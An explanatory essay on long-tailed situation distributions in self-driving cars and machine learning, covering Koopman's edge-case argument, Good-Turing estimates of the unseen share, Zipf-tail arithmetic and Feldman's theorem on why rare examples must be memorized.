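# Long-tailed situations and the persistence of rare AI failures

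## The argument that rare failures never end

An AI system operating in the open world encounters a few kinds of situation all the time and a very large number of others almost never. Many safety engineers and some critics of machine learning infer that such a system will always encounter cases its training did not prepare it for, and so will always fail occasionally. The argument developed around driverless cars, where engineers call the rare situations "edge cases" or "the long tail".

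Phil Koopman, a self-driving car safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a stop sign in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). In one scene, a pedestrian rests a hand on the post of a sign fixed in the ground. A car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and drive on. In the other, a road worker is holding the post, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set contains pedestrians, posts and stop signs, but it may not contain this arrangement of them. The visible clues are slight, such as the foot of the pole and perhaps a high-visibility vest, and the work zone may still be out of sight around a corner.

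### Common types and rare types

A *situation type* is a class of cases that call for the same response. The two stop signs belong to different types because they call for different driving, even if the pictures look alike. A red car braking ahead and a blue car braking ahead belong to the same type. *nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, uses much the same criterion, counting a clip as valuable long-tail data only if its unusual element clearly changes what the car has to do.

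Suppose an imaginary car logs every situation that requires a response, and the log settles into these invented proportions:

| Group | Example | Number of types | Share of encounters, each type | Share of encounters, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Car ahead brakes for a red light | 10 | 7% | 70% |
| Occasional | Worker holds a stop sign by a closed lane | 100 | 0.2% | 20% |
| Rare | Flooded road at night | 10,000 | 0.001% | 10% |

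Each rare type accounts for one encounter in 100,000, but the 10,000 rare types together account for a tenth of the car's encounters. A distribution like this, with very many types that are each rare but together make up a substantial share, is called *long-tailed* or heavy-tailed. If there were only 10 rare types, together they would account for one encounter in 10,000, and engineers could work through the list by hand.

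The pattern also appears outside driving. John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, saw it at a mortgage startup and described it in *Value of the Long Tail*. His team automated about 90% of the approval conditions, weighted by how often they came up, and found that most loans still needed a human. Each unusual condition was rare, but most loans had one, such as alimony income, a half-finished roof repair, or an ex-spouse on the title.

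### The four premises

Koopman put the argument against a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He stated it more fully in *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), where he wrote of "an essentially infinite number of edge cases", each very rare, that together happen often enough to be a problem. Taken apart, the argument has four premises:

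1. The situations a system meets in use are long-tailed.
2. Any finite amount of experience therefore leaves a real share of future cases belonging to types the system has not yet met.
3. Systems tend to fail on types they have not met.
4. Repairing failures one at a time removes too little of the tail.

Premise 1 is a claim about the world. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a driving simulator built from dashcam videos, relies on this premise: even within a fixed operating domain (the places, conditions and tasks in which a system may act), each extra hour of fleet driving mostly adds more common scenes.

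Premise 2 follows from premise 1 by arithmetic if future cases come from the same source as past ones. After 10,000 encounters, the imaginary car has seen each everyday type about 700 times and each occasional type about 20 times. It has not seen nine in ten of the rare types, so about 9% of its next encounters, the *unseen share*, will be of types new to it.

Premise 3 is a claim about machines, and it could be false even if premises 1 and 2 were true. Koopman describes a test car in Australia that misjudged its distance from kangaroos because it assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. But a car can also act correctly in a situation it has never seen. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2023) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that if a network mistakes an unfamiliar sign ordering a stop for a different sign that also orders a stop,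 the car still does the right thing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, extends premise 3 to neural networks in general, which he calls "lousy at outliers", and he has made versions of that claim since the 1990s. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) agrees that current driving models get sharply worse on rare events, but proposes common-sense reasoning as the solution, not more data. If that is right, premise 3 is true of some designs but not others.

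Whether premises 2 and 3 can both be true also depends on how finely the types are divided. Abrecht and colleagues observe that the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. If each exact image were its own type, every case would be unseen and premise 2 would be trivially true, but premise 3 would be false, since cars cope with new images many times a second. If the types were very broad, such as "something is in the way", a system would soon meet them all and premise 2 would be false. The argument needs a single level of description at which both premises hold. Sorting cases by the response they require is a sensible choice, but the premises might not both hold at that level either.

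Wentworth gives a combinatorial argument for premise 4 in *What's Hard About Long Tails?*. He imagines a car with 100 subsystems in which any six can interact to cause a problem. He counts 100<sup>6</sup>, or a trillion, possible distinct failures, and fixing one does not fix the others. The number of different sets of six is actually about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to fix by hand. One reader reasonably objected that the number of possible failures does not make them likely. If a few thousand combinations cause nearly all the trouble, finding and fixing them will work well, so premise 4 depends on premise 1 and on how the probability is spread over the tail. Koopman makes a similar point with a hypothetical billion-mile road test.

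### Three conclusions of different strength

Writers on the subject often slide between three conclusions, and the premises support them to very different degrees.

One claim is that new situation types never stop appearing. This is true only if the supply of types is unlimited or the world keeps changing. The invented table has a fixed set of 10,110 types, and the car would almost certainly have met them all after two million encounters. Real roads do change, however. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, whose riders a detector trained on older data would generally class as pedestrians. Developers accept the practical version of this conclusion. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo concedes that it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road", and it uses simulation to encounter some of them first.

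Another conclusion is that the error rate never reaches zero. Write $U$ for the unseen share, $f$ for the failure rate on unseen types and $s$ for the failure rate on types the system has already met. The overall error rate is then

$$E = Uf + (1-U)s.$$

A permanent supply of new types keeps $U$ above zero, but it keeps $E$ above zero only if $f$ is also above zero. $E$ can also stay positive without a tail, through occasional errors on familiar cases. That failures never reach zero is a weak criticism, because the same is true of human drivers, who, as Koopman says, eventually see something they have never encountered and muddle through.

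The argument's practical conclusion is that the error rate never gets low enough to be acceptable. The premises as stated don't establish this, because they contain no quantities. If 1% of encounters are new to the car and it fails on one in a thousand of those, new types cause one failure per 100,000 encounters. Frequencies alone can't determine whether that is tolerable, because the answer also depends on what a failure does and on who is judging. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, quote the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, under which a risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

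The bar can be high. Russell Ong, who leads product management at the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew (2026) that traditional carmakers had hoped for something like 99.9% and learned that they needed closer to 99.997%, which allows about 33 times fewer failures. Elon Musk accepts premise 1 and still expects to clear the bar. In a post quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), he wrote that reality has "a super long tail of complexity" and that roughly 10 billion miles of training data would be enough for safe unsupervised driving. Tesla had logged nearly 6 billion by the autumn of 2025. Koopman thinks that clearing the bar is easily a decade away, if anyone can do it at all, but he agrees that safety depends on catching enough edge cases for people to accept the rest, rather than on catching every one.

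### What an edge case is

The field has no settled vocabulary. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that people discussed the "long-tail challenge" without clearly defining it, and *SAIL* (2026) makes the same complaint about "long-tail trajectories". Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, report that some engineers reserve "edge case" for one parameter at an extreme, such as very poor visibility, and "corner case" for a rare combination of normal conditions, while much of the literature uses the terms interchangeably.

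Koopman gives the most useful working definition of an *edge case*, which is a situation that is rare in, or missing from, a system's training data, whether or not people find it unusual. The same situation can therefore be an edge case for one system and not for another. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a dataset in which 88% of the scenarios take place by day, so it treats night driving as long-tail, even though night itself is common. Conversely, one older taxonomy lists traffic jams as anomalies, but Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that the self-driving systems BMW and Daimler sell for limited conditions operate only in traffic jams.

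A situation can be missing from the data for different reasons, and the reason affects the remedy. Suppose a company collects driving data on dry days and on rainy days. A patch of spilled oil that makes a dry road slippery is rare, but it lies inside the distribution the data came from, so enough dry-day driving will eventually record one. A flooded or frozen road lies *outside the training distribution*, and the company could collect data on dry and rainy days forever without recording one. The same may be true of a damp road after the rain has stopped, which falls between the two sets of data and may be wrongly grouped with either. The worker's stop sign is different again, because every ingredient is familiar and only the combination is new. Premise 2, strictly read, covers cases that the same source would eventually produce. Cases from outside the distribution add to the unseen share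 by an amount that cannot be estimated from counts of past driving.

Software has trouble with these distinctions too. Shin and Chung (2024) note in *Representation Norm Amplification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tail Learning* that image classifiers trained on long-tailed data often cannot tell a rare member of a known class from something that belongs to no known class.

### Many rare events, or a few terrible ones

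Koopman also compares severe crashes to a lottery. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so the results of a million tickets would almost certainly not include one, even though it is the prize people dream of when they buy a ticket. He estimates that the chance of dying in a crash on a given mile is about the same as the chance of winning the grand prize with three tickets.

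The lottery comparison explains well how a large sample can miss what matters most, but it describes a different kind of tail. A lottery has only a few prizes, and the rarest matters because it is so large, whereas the rare types in the invented table matter because there are 10,000 of them. A *fat tail of harms*, in which a few extreme events cause much of the total loss, can exist without a long tail of frequencies, and vice versa.

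Experts confuse two kinds of long tail, one made up of many rare events and one in which a few events are enormous. The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, calls a distribution long-tailed if its events are individually very rare but significant overall. His example, however, is a fat tail of sizes, a trillion numbers that are nearly all small but average 100,000 because a thousand of them are around 100 trillion. Wentworth's essay opens with a fire insurer whose expected losses are infinite, and stay infinite after it learns to prevent 95% of fires. When a reader pointed out that an insurer's liability is capped, Wentworth agreed that long-tail problems mostly come from large numbers of unrelated rare events with bounded consequences, with existential risks as the main exception.

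The four premises are about how often situations occur, but a conclusion about safety must also consider severity, because risk combines the probability of a harm with how severe it is. Some rare types of situation are harmless, such as Rahmani and colleagues' example of a strange object far from the road. Liu and Feng describe a different problem, the "curse of rarity", which would remain even if every fatal crash were of the same type. A fleet as safe as human drivers would cover about 100 million miles per fatality, so nearly all of its data would carry little information about the events its developers most want to prevent.

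### A definition that cannot lose

Koopman, writing after a run of recalls and embarrassing news reports, adds a stronger claim to his definition. Unless the equipment is faulty, he says, any mistake by a driverless car is "by definition" an edge case, because it shows that the car was "under-trained" for what it met. Under this rule, if a car runs an ordinary red light of a kind that is common in its training data, the light becomes an edge case because the car ran it. No failure could then be evidence against the claim that failures come from edge cases, so no list of failures, however long, can be evidence for it.

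Tech Brew reported that many robotaxi mishaps, including trouble around school buses, do not qualify as edge cases because the situations are relatively common. Koopman would say that they do qualify. This kind of dispute settles little, because the two could agree about what happened in every case and still disagree about whether to call it an edge case.

He wants the rule because companies use "rare edge case" as an excuse, and he wants to judge rarity from the car's perspective, not the public's. He expects objections and attributes them to doubts about whether better training is possible. Those doubts matter, because if a car keeps failing after its developers have added plenty of examples, the fault may lie in its sensors or the model's design, and "under-trained" is the wrong diagnosis.

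Older definitions have a similar flaw. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) defines a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern system cannot predict. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black held that a situation stops being an edge case once designers have identified and handled it. By that definition, edge cases include only the failures, however many situations designers have handled.

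Avoiding this problem requires deciding what counts as an edge case before looking at what the system did. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as a new observation $x$ with correct label $y$ whose probability under the training data is close to zero, $P_{D}(x,y) \approx 0$, whether or not the system fails on it. The definition has drawbacks, since any exact camera image has a probability near zero and someone must again choose how finely to describe the scene, but it allows premises 1 and 3 to be tested.

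Testing premise 1 means counting types of situation in driving logs that nobody selected for failures. *WOD-E2E* (2025) draws on Waymo logs that span millions of miles and reports that the vast majority show ordinary driving. This establishes that common cases dominate, but not whether the rare remainder adds up to a tenth of all encounters or a ten-thousandth, and the argument depends on the difference. Koopman's own slides in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) used the heading "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)".

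Testing premise 3 means sorting cases by how well the training data cover them before comparing the failure rates $f$ and $s$. If the two rates are close, the car will handle situations in the tail about as well as any others, however long the tail is.

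## How much stays unseen after a given amount of experience

The imaginary car's unseen share was easy to work out because the table listed the frequency of every type. Nobody has such a table for real roads, but engineers have a log of what their cars have met. Premise 2 is a claim about what share of future situations will be of types missing from that log. Engineers can estimate this share without knowing any frequencies, by counting the types that appear in the log exactly once.

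### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose the next encounter belongs to type $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the log holds $n$ encounters drawn independently from the same distribution. The unseen share $U_n$, which statisticians call the *missing mass*, is the sum of $p_i$ over all the types missing from the log. Type $i$ is missing with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the average unseen share is

$$\overline{U}_n = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

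Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, showed how to estimate this sum from the log alone. If someone samples animals from an unknown population, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is approximately the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals sampled. Good gave much of the credit to Alan Turing, who had suggested the central formula to him years earlier. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, trace the formula to Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher.

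The estimate works because an encounter's type is missing from the rest of the log exactly when the encounter is a *singleton*, the only example of its type. The proportion of singletons is therefore the proportion of encounters that would have been new to a log one entry shorter. Algebraically, type $i$ appears exactly once with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, and adding this up over all types and dividing by $n$ gives $\overline{U}_{n-1}$.

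If a company has logged 1,000 incidents and 170 of them are singletons, there is about a 17% chance that the next incident will be of a new type. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) gives a guarantee for this kind of estimate that holds for any frequencies, even with infinitely many types. It also cites a sharper result by Herbert Robbins, that the mean squared error is at most about $1/n$. For 1,000 incidents, that is a typical error of about three percentage points or less. After 10,000 encounters, the imaginary car's log would contain about 905 singletons, nearly all from the rare group, so the method would give an estimate of about 9%, which matches the figure implied by the table.

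The estimated chance that the next observation will be of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Dividing by the number of types instead gives a very different answer. Efron and Thisted (1976) counted 31,534 different words in Shakespeare's known works, of which 14,376, almost half, occur only once. But the works contain about 885,000 words in total, so the chance that the next word of a newly found play would be absent from the known works is about 1.6%.

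The estimate can be misleading for two reasons. First, encounters in real logs come in clumps. A single snowstorm may add hundreds of related encounters within an hour, which leaves fewer singletons than the same number of encounters spread over a year, so the estimate comes out too low. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, acknowledge the same problem in language, where each word depends on the words before it, and treat independent draws as a starting point. Second, the estimate describes only the process that filled the log. In the example, 17% of *incidents* are of new types, but the share of ordinary driving that is new to the car could be far smaller.

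### How quickly a Zipf tail shrinks

The Good-Turing estimate gives the current unseen share. Predicting how that share will fall with more data requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. The usual assumption is Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common type has probability $p_i = C/i^\beta$. The constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If there are infinitely many types, the Zipf exponent $\beta$ must be greater than 1, because otherwise the sum is infinite.

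After $n$ encounters, the car has met type $i$ about $np_i$ times on average. Types for which this number is well above 1 are almost certainly in the log, and types for which it is well below 1 mostly aren't. The boundary lies at the rank $r$ where $np_r = 1$, which gives

$$r = (Cn)^{1/\beta}.$$

The number of distinct types in the log is roughly $r$, so it grows as $n^{1/\beta}$. The unseen share is roughly the total probability of everything ranked beyond $r$:

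$$U_n \approx \int_r^\infty \frac{C}{x^{\beta}}\,dx = \frac{C}{\beta-1}\,r^{-(\beta-1)} \;\propto\; n^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}.$$

The sharp boundary at rank $r$ is an approximation, because by chance a few types beyond it appear in the log and a few common ones don't. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, give the exact long-run results. The approximation gets both exponents right but the constants wrong. The paper's formulas also imply that, for large $n$, the unseen share is close to $1/\beta$ times the number of distinct types seen, divided by $n$. The table uses the exact constants for two exponents.

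| Encounters logged | Types seen, β = 2 | Unseen share, β = 2 | Types seen, β = 1.25 | Unseen share, β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 138 | 0.69% | 2,150 | 17% |
| 1 million | 1,380 | 0.069% | 85,500 | 6.8% |
| 100 million | 13,800 | 0.0069% | 3.4 million | 2.7% |

The unseen share falls as $n^{-1/2}$ when $\beta = 2$ and as $n^{-1/5}$ when $\beta = 1.25$. In general, cutting it a hundredfold takes $100^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$ times as much data, which is $100^2$ (10,000) times as much for $\beta = 2$ and $100^5$ (10 billion) times as much for $\beta = 1.25$. A fleet that logs a million encounters a day would need about 27 years to cut its first-day unseen share a hundredfold if $\beta = 2$, and about 27 million years if $\beta = 1.25$.

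### New types forever, at a falling rate

In both worlds there are infinitely many types and the car will eventually meet every one, however rare, so the number of types seen rises without limit. But the chance that any given encounter is with a new type falls toward zero, so the number of types seen grows more slowly than the number of encounters. Gnedin and colleagues show that this is true of every fixed distribution, not just Zipf's.

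The error rate can therefore reach zero, or come arbitrarily close to it, even if new situations never stop appearing. In the formula $E = Uf + (1-U)s$, new types contribute $Uf$, which can't exceed $U$ even if the car fails on every one of them. As long as the world stays the same, $U$ shrinks toward zero with experience, so this contribution does too. Only errors on familiar types, or changes in the world, can keep the total error from shrinking toward zero as well.

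The two facts are easy to confuse because people see how many failures a fleet has, not how often it fails. With $\beta = 2$, only about one encounter in 14,500 is new after 100 million encounters. A fleet that logs a million encounters a day still meets some 70 new types every day, and if it mishandles a few of them, a strange video will appear online most weeks. A fleet ten times larger would meet even more new types per day, although each encounter would be less likely to be new once its log had grown. A steady supply of odd failures is therefore weak evidence about the failure rate.

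How slow the decline is matters a great deal for the practical conclusion, that error never becomes low enough. Take the 99.997% that Russell Ong of iMerit gave as the carmakers' requirement, and assume pessimistically that the car fails on every new type and handles every known one. With $\beta = 2$ the unseen share reaches that level after about 530 million encounters, a year and a half for the million-a-day fleet. With $\beta = 1.25$ it takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ encounters, or some 170 trillion years. A person who believes the first figure and a person who believes the second could agree on all four premises and disagree completely about whether to keep driving and collecting. (How fast a model learns from the data it collects is a separate matter.)

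In a fixed world, the unseen share is certain to decline to zero, but the general theory guarantees no particular speed without some assumption about the tail. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any sequence of numbers falling to zero, however slowly, some distribution has an average unseen share that stays above that sequence at every step.

### If the list of types is finite

If there are only $K$ types, however, the average unseen share is never more than $K/(en)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. Berend and Kontorovich derive this bound and prove that it is nearly the best possible. It holds because each type contributes at most $1/(en)$ to the average. A type contributes most when its frequency is close to $1/n$, since a more common type is probably in the log already and a rarer one has little probability to contribute. Once every type has had a fair chance to appear, the unseen share falls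 even faster, because each type's chance of still being missing shrinks exponentially.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives an example with 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law with $\beta = 1$, an exponent that is possible only because the number of types is finite. About 17% of 50,000 samples are singletons, so about 17% of the probability is still unseen. The same formula gives 2.4% for ten times as many samples and 0.00014% for a hundred times as many. With infinitely many types and $\beta = 1.25$, the same hundredfold increase would cut the unseen share by a factor of only 2.5.

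Researchers have followed the tail of word frequencies over very long samples of text. Under Heaps' law, the number of distinct words in a text grows as a power of its length. Boytsov (2017), in *A Simple Derivation of the Heap's Law from the Generalized Zipf's Law*, derives this from Zipf's law, with an exponent of approximately $1/\beta$, as in the derivation above. The law holds over a few orders of magnitude, but *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) reports that growth slows in very long texts as unused common words become scarce. *Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* (2016) found that the exponent falls as the collection of books grows, and reproduced the fall with a Zipf distribution cut off at 3.97 million words.

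Driving could behave the same way, and if it does, a power law fitted to the first few million miles will be too pessimistic about the next few billion. But the vocabulary data also give a reason not to trust the cut-off. The Google Books exponent fluctuates in a way that the fixed distributions did not reproduce, and the study attributes this to changes in the language.

### What a sample cannot settle

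Checking which tail fits a sample better can help us choose between the finite world and the infinite one, but only up to a point.

In the early 1940s a naturalist named Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once each, 74 species twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, tell the story to introduce a formula that Good and Toulmin published in 1956. If $\Phi_i$ is the number of species caught exactly $i$ times, and the new sample will be $t$ times as large as the old one, the expected number of new species is

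$$t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2 + t^3\,\Phi_3 - \cdots$$

For another two years, $t$ is 1, and Corbet's figures give $118 - 74 + 44 - \cdots = 75$ new species. For another four years, $t$ is 2, and the same figures give 8,388. Leaving out Corbet's last column, the six species he caught fifteen times, changes the second estimate to −188,220. Once the new sample is larger than the old one, the powers of $t$ outweigh the data.

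Orlitsky and colleagues repair the formula by damping its later terms. The repaired version works for a new sample up to about $\log n$ times as large as the original $n$ observations, or about 14 times as large when $n$ is a million. They prove that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the distribution. The error grows steadily as the new sample approaches that limit. Ignoring constant factors, their basic guarantee for a million observations is already no better, when the new sample is ten times as large, than always guessing that half of the new observations will be new types. The forecasts in the Zipf table extend 10,000 or 10 billion times beyond the data, so they depend almost entirely on the assumption that the tail keeps its shape.

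The total number of types is even harder to estimate. Methods for estimating it require the user to supply the minimum frequency of any type, which a safety engineer does not know. Efron and Thisted estimated that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words beyond those he used. They wrote of the most he could have known, "No upper bound is possible".

The imaginary car shows why. After two million encounters, its log almost certainly contains all 10,110 types and no singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share is zero. Suppose the world also contains a billion further types that share a total probability of one in ten million. There is an 82% chance that the car has met none of them, and its log would then be the same as if they didn't exist. A fleet with a million encounters a day would meet one of these types about every ten days, and practically never the same one twice. If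 each of them caused a serious crash, the fleet would have a steady crash rate, with no sign of it in the car's log. In general, a log of $n$ encounters can't rule out a further tail whose total probability is well below $1/n$, however many types that tail contains.

The guaranteed error of at most three percentage points for a thousand incidents is tolerable when the unseen share is 17%, but useless when it is one in ten million. For very rare events, the *relative* error matters, and Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator can keep it small for every distribution. They construct pairs of thin-tailed distributions that can produce identical samples even though the unseen share in one is 1.4 times that in the other.

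Heavy tails make the unseen share easier to measure. If frequencies follow a power law, the Good-Turing estimate converges in relative terms, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that it converges almost as fast as any estimator could. Under that assumption, engineers can also estimate the exponent from the log, since Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the number of singletons divided by the number of types seen approaches $1/\beta$. For Shakespeare the ratio is 0.46, which would make $\beta$ about 2.2. But the calculation gives a number whether or not the frequencies follow a power law. Engineers can measure the unseen share well if premise 1 is right. If it is wrong, the unseen share is small, and they can't measure it.

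### Is driving long-tailed?

The best-documented long tails in machine learning are in collections of images and text. Feldman, who uses long tails in a theorem about why learners must memorize rare examples, cites SUN, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs. A few classes of object in SUN have very many examples, and most have few. There is also a long tail within a class. Buses, for example, appear in a few common patterns of visible and hidden parts and in many rare ones. These patterns are closer to situation types than object classes are, but the benchmark records what its makers collected, which may not match what a car encounters on the road.

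For driving itself, the broadest recent evidence comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*. They used recordings of human drivers on German highways and at intersections and on freeways in the United States and China, along with automated vehicles from Waymo, the Argoverse 2 dataset and several car-following experiments. A neural network looked at the last 12 time steps, 2.4 seconds in all, and predicted a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, together with a standard deviation. The researchers then measured how far the real acceleration fell from the prediction, in units of that standard deviation. They found that the probability of a deviation larger than $\sigma$ follows a shifted power law,

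$$\delta(\sigma) = \left(1 + \frac{\sigma}{a}\right)^{1/k},$$

where $a$ sets the scale and $k$, a negative number, sets how heavy the tail is.

The shifted power law fits well. The average $R^2$, the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, is 0.976 for automated vehicles and 0.972 for human drivers, and the lowest is 0.741. On average, the normal distribution, which many traffic simulators assume, underestimates the probability of a deviation beyond five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000, whereas the shifted power law comes within about 12%. Simulated human drivers with normally distributed deviations had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. With the shifted power law they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 per million in reality.

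This is good evidence that extreme manoeuvres are far more common than a bell curve implies, and that a simulator built on a bell curve will make driving look safer than it is. It is less clear how heavy the tail is. The fitted values of $k$ run from $-0.015$ to $-0.809$ across the datasets. At the mild end, for human drivers at one of the intersections, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential over the range of the data. The exponential is the standard example of a light tail. *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, a set of slides by the Caltech computer scientist Wierman, defines a heavy tail as one that eventually outweighs every exponential. Wierman notes that researchers have reported heavy tails in the structure of the internet and in power networks, and that many of the resulting disputes are unresolved.

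More importantly for premise 1, the study measures the size of deviations, not how many types of situation there are or how often each occurs. A single type, such as a car ahead braking hard, can produce anything from a trivial deviation to an extreme one, depending on the gap and the driver's alertness. A city could also contain 10,000 rare types that all call for gentle braking, and they would barely show up in a plot of acceleration. The fits therefore support a fat tail of sizes but don't show whether the types of situation have a long tail.

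To measure the unseen share for driving, someone would have to count the types of situation in an unselected driving log, plot that count against the number of encounters, and report how many types appeared only once. The result would depend on how finely they divided situations into types, so a Good-Turing estimate for driving means little without the list of types used. If one team records "worker holding a stop sign" and another also records whether the worker stands to the left or to the right, the second team will find more types that appear only once in the same miles and report a larger unseen share.

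## Why rare cases have to be memorized

A driving log that contains nearly every type of situation is useful only if the car learns something from the types that appear in it once or twice. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* studies learners, which are procedures that turn training examples into models. It proves that when situation types are long-tailed, a learner can come close to the best possible accuracy only by memorizing examples that appear just once, including many that will turn out to be useless.

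### A puzzle about overfitting

Neural networks that classify images typically get 95% to 100% of their training examples right, even when they get only 50% to 80% of new examples right. Large training sets contain outliers and labelling mistakes, so the networks must be reproducing the mistakes too, such as classifying a horse as a donkey because someone labelled it that way. Feldman cites an experiment in which researchers gave every photograph in ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, a random label. A standard network still learned more than 90% of the labels, although no pattern linked them to the photographs and the network did no better than chance on new ones.

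The most accurate models on many benchmarks fit nearly all their training examples, including outliers. Classical learning theory treats this as a fault, because fitting an outlier makes a model more complex without improving its accuracy on other cases. Earlier theorists had proved that perfect fitting can be harmless, but in the problems they studied, methods that left some examples unfitted did just as well, so their results don't explain why the best models fit outliers. Feldman's explanation is that fitting outliers makes models more accurate.

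### What one example can reveal

Feldman models data as a mixture of many situation types, which he calls subpopulations. Each type has one correct label and a frequency. The learner may have a list of the frequencies, but the list doesn't match them to types. In the hardest version, the labels of other types give no information about the label of a type missing from the training data.

One of his examples uses a training set of 1,000 cases. Half of the probability is spread over 500 uncommon types, each with a frequency of one in a thousand, and the other half over 500,000 extremely rare types, each with a frequency of one in a million. About 184 of the uncommon types and about 500 of the extremely rare ones will appear exactly once in the training set. Those 184 uncommon types will make up 18.4% of future cases, so their labels are well worth learning, but the 500 extremely rare types will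 make up only 0.05%, so their labels are practically worthless.

The learner can't tell from a single example how common its type is, so it can't separate the 184 singletons worth memorizing from the 500 that aren't. It has to either fit all 684 or give up as much as 18 points of accuracy. Fitting the 500 does no harm in this model, because their types almost never come back.

Feldman also shows why standard theory leads to the wrong choice here. Its guarantees have to hold even if every singleton is useless, so a learner that relied on those guarantees to decide how much to fit would ignore all the singletons.

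To separate memorizing from ordinary learning, he defines a *memorization score* for each training example. Let $A$ be the learner, $S$ the training set, $(x_i, y_i)$ an example with its label, and $S^{\setminus i}$ the training set without that example. Then

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $h$ is the model that training produces and the probabilities come from random choices during training. If the score is near 0, the other examples were enough to get this one right. If it is near 1, the model gets the example right only because it trained on it. Averaged over the training set, the score equals the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. A network that gets 100% of its training examples right and 76% of new ones must therefore have an average score of about 0.24.

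### The price of not fitting

Let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest average error that any learner could achieve with $n$ training examples. Feldman's theorem, in its simplest form, is

$$\mathrm{err}(A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ fails to fit}],$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

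where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen type. The quantity $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is proportional to the chance that a type with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once, so $\tau_1$ is an average of the frequencies, weighted by that chance. In words, $\tau_1$ is the frequency we should expect a type to have if it has appeared exactly once. In the example with 1,000 training examples, it is about 0.00027.

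The proof adds up the error type by type. Each type in the training set contributes its expected frequency times the chance that the model gets it wrong. In this setting, labels carry no information about frequencies, so every singleton has expected frequency $\tau_1$, whatever its label. The best learner therefore fits every type it has seen and chooses the most likely label for the rest, since no learner can do better on types missing from the training set. Any other learner's error rises by $\tau_1$ for each singleton it gets wrong.

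The penalty is large only if a substantial share of the probability belongs to types with frequencies near $1/n$. Much more common types appear many times, and much rarer ones aren't worth learning. Feldman proves that if no types have frequencies near $1/n$, ignoring the singletons adds almost no error, however many there are. The imaginary car's rare types each have a frequency of one in 100,000, so learning from singletons matters most after about 100,000 encounters. At that point, the car will fail on 3.7% of encounters if it fails on every type it hasn't met, and on 7.4% if it also ignores every type it has met only once. After a million encounters, only about five singletons would remain.

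### The Zipf example

Feldman applies the theorem to his Zipf example, which has 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of them singletons. In this example, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, or roughly one in 106,000. If a learner got every singleton's type wrong, the extra error would be $0.17 \times 0.47$, or about 8 percentage points. With ten equally likely classes, a learner that guesses is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the extra error to about 7 points.

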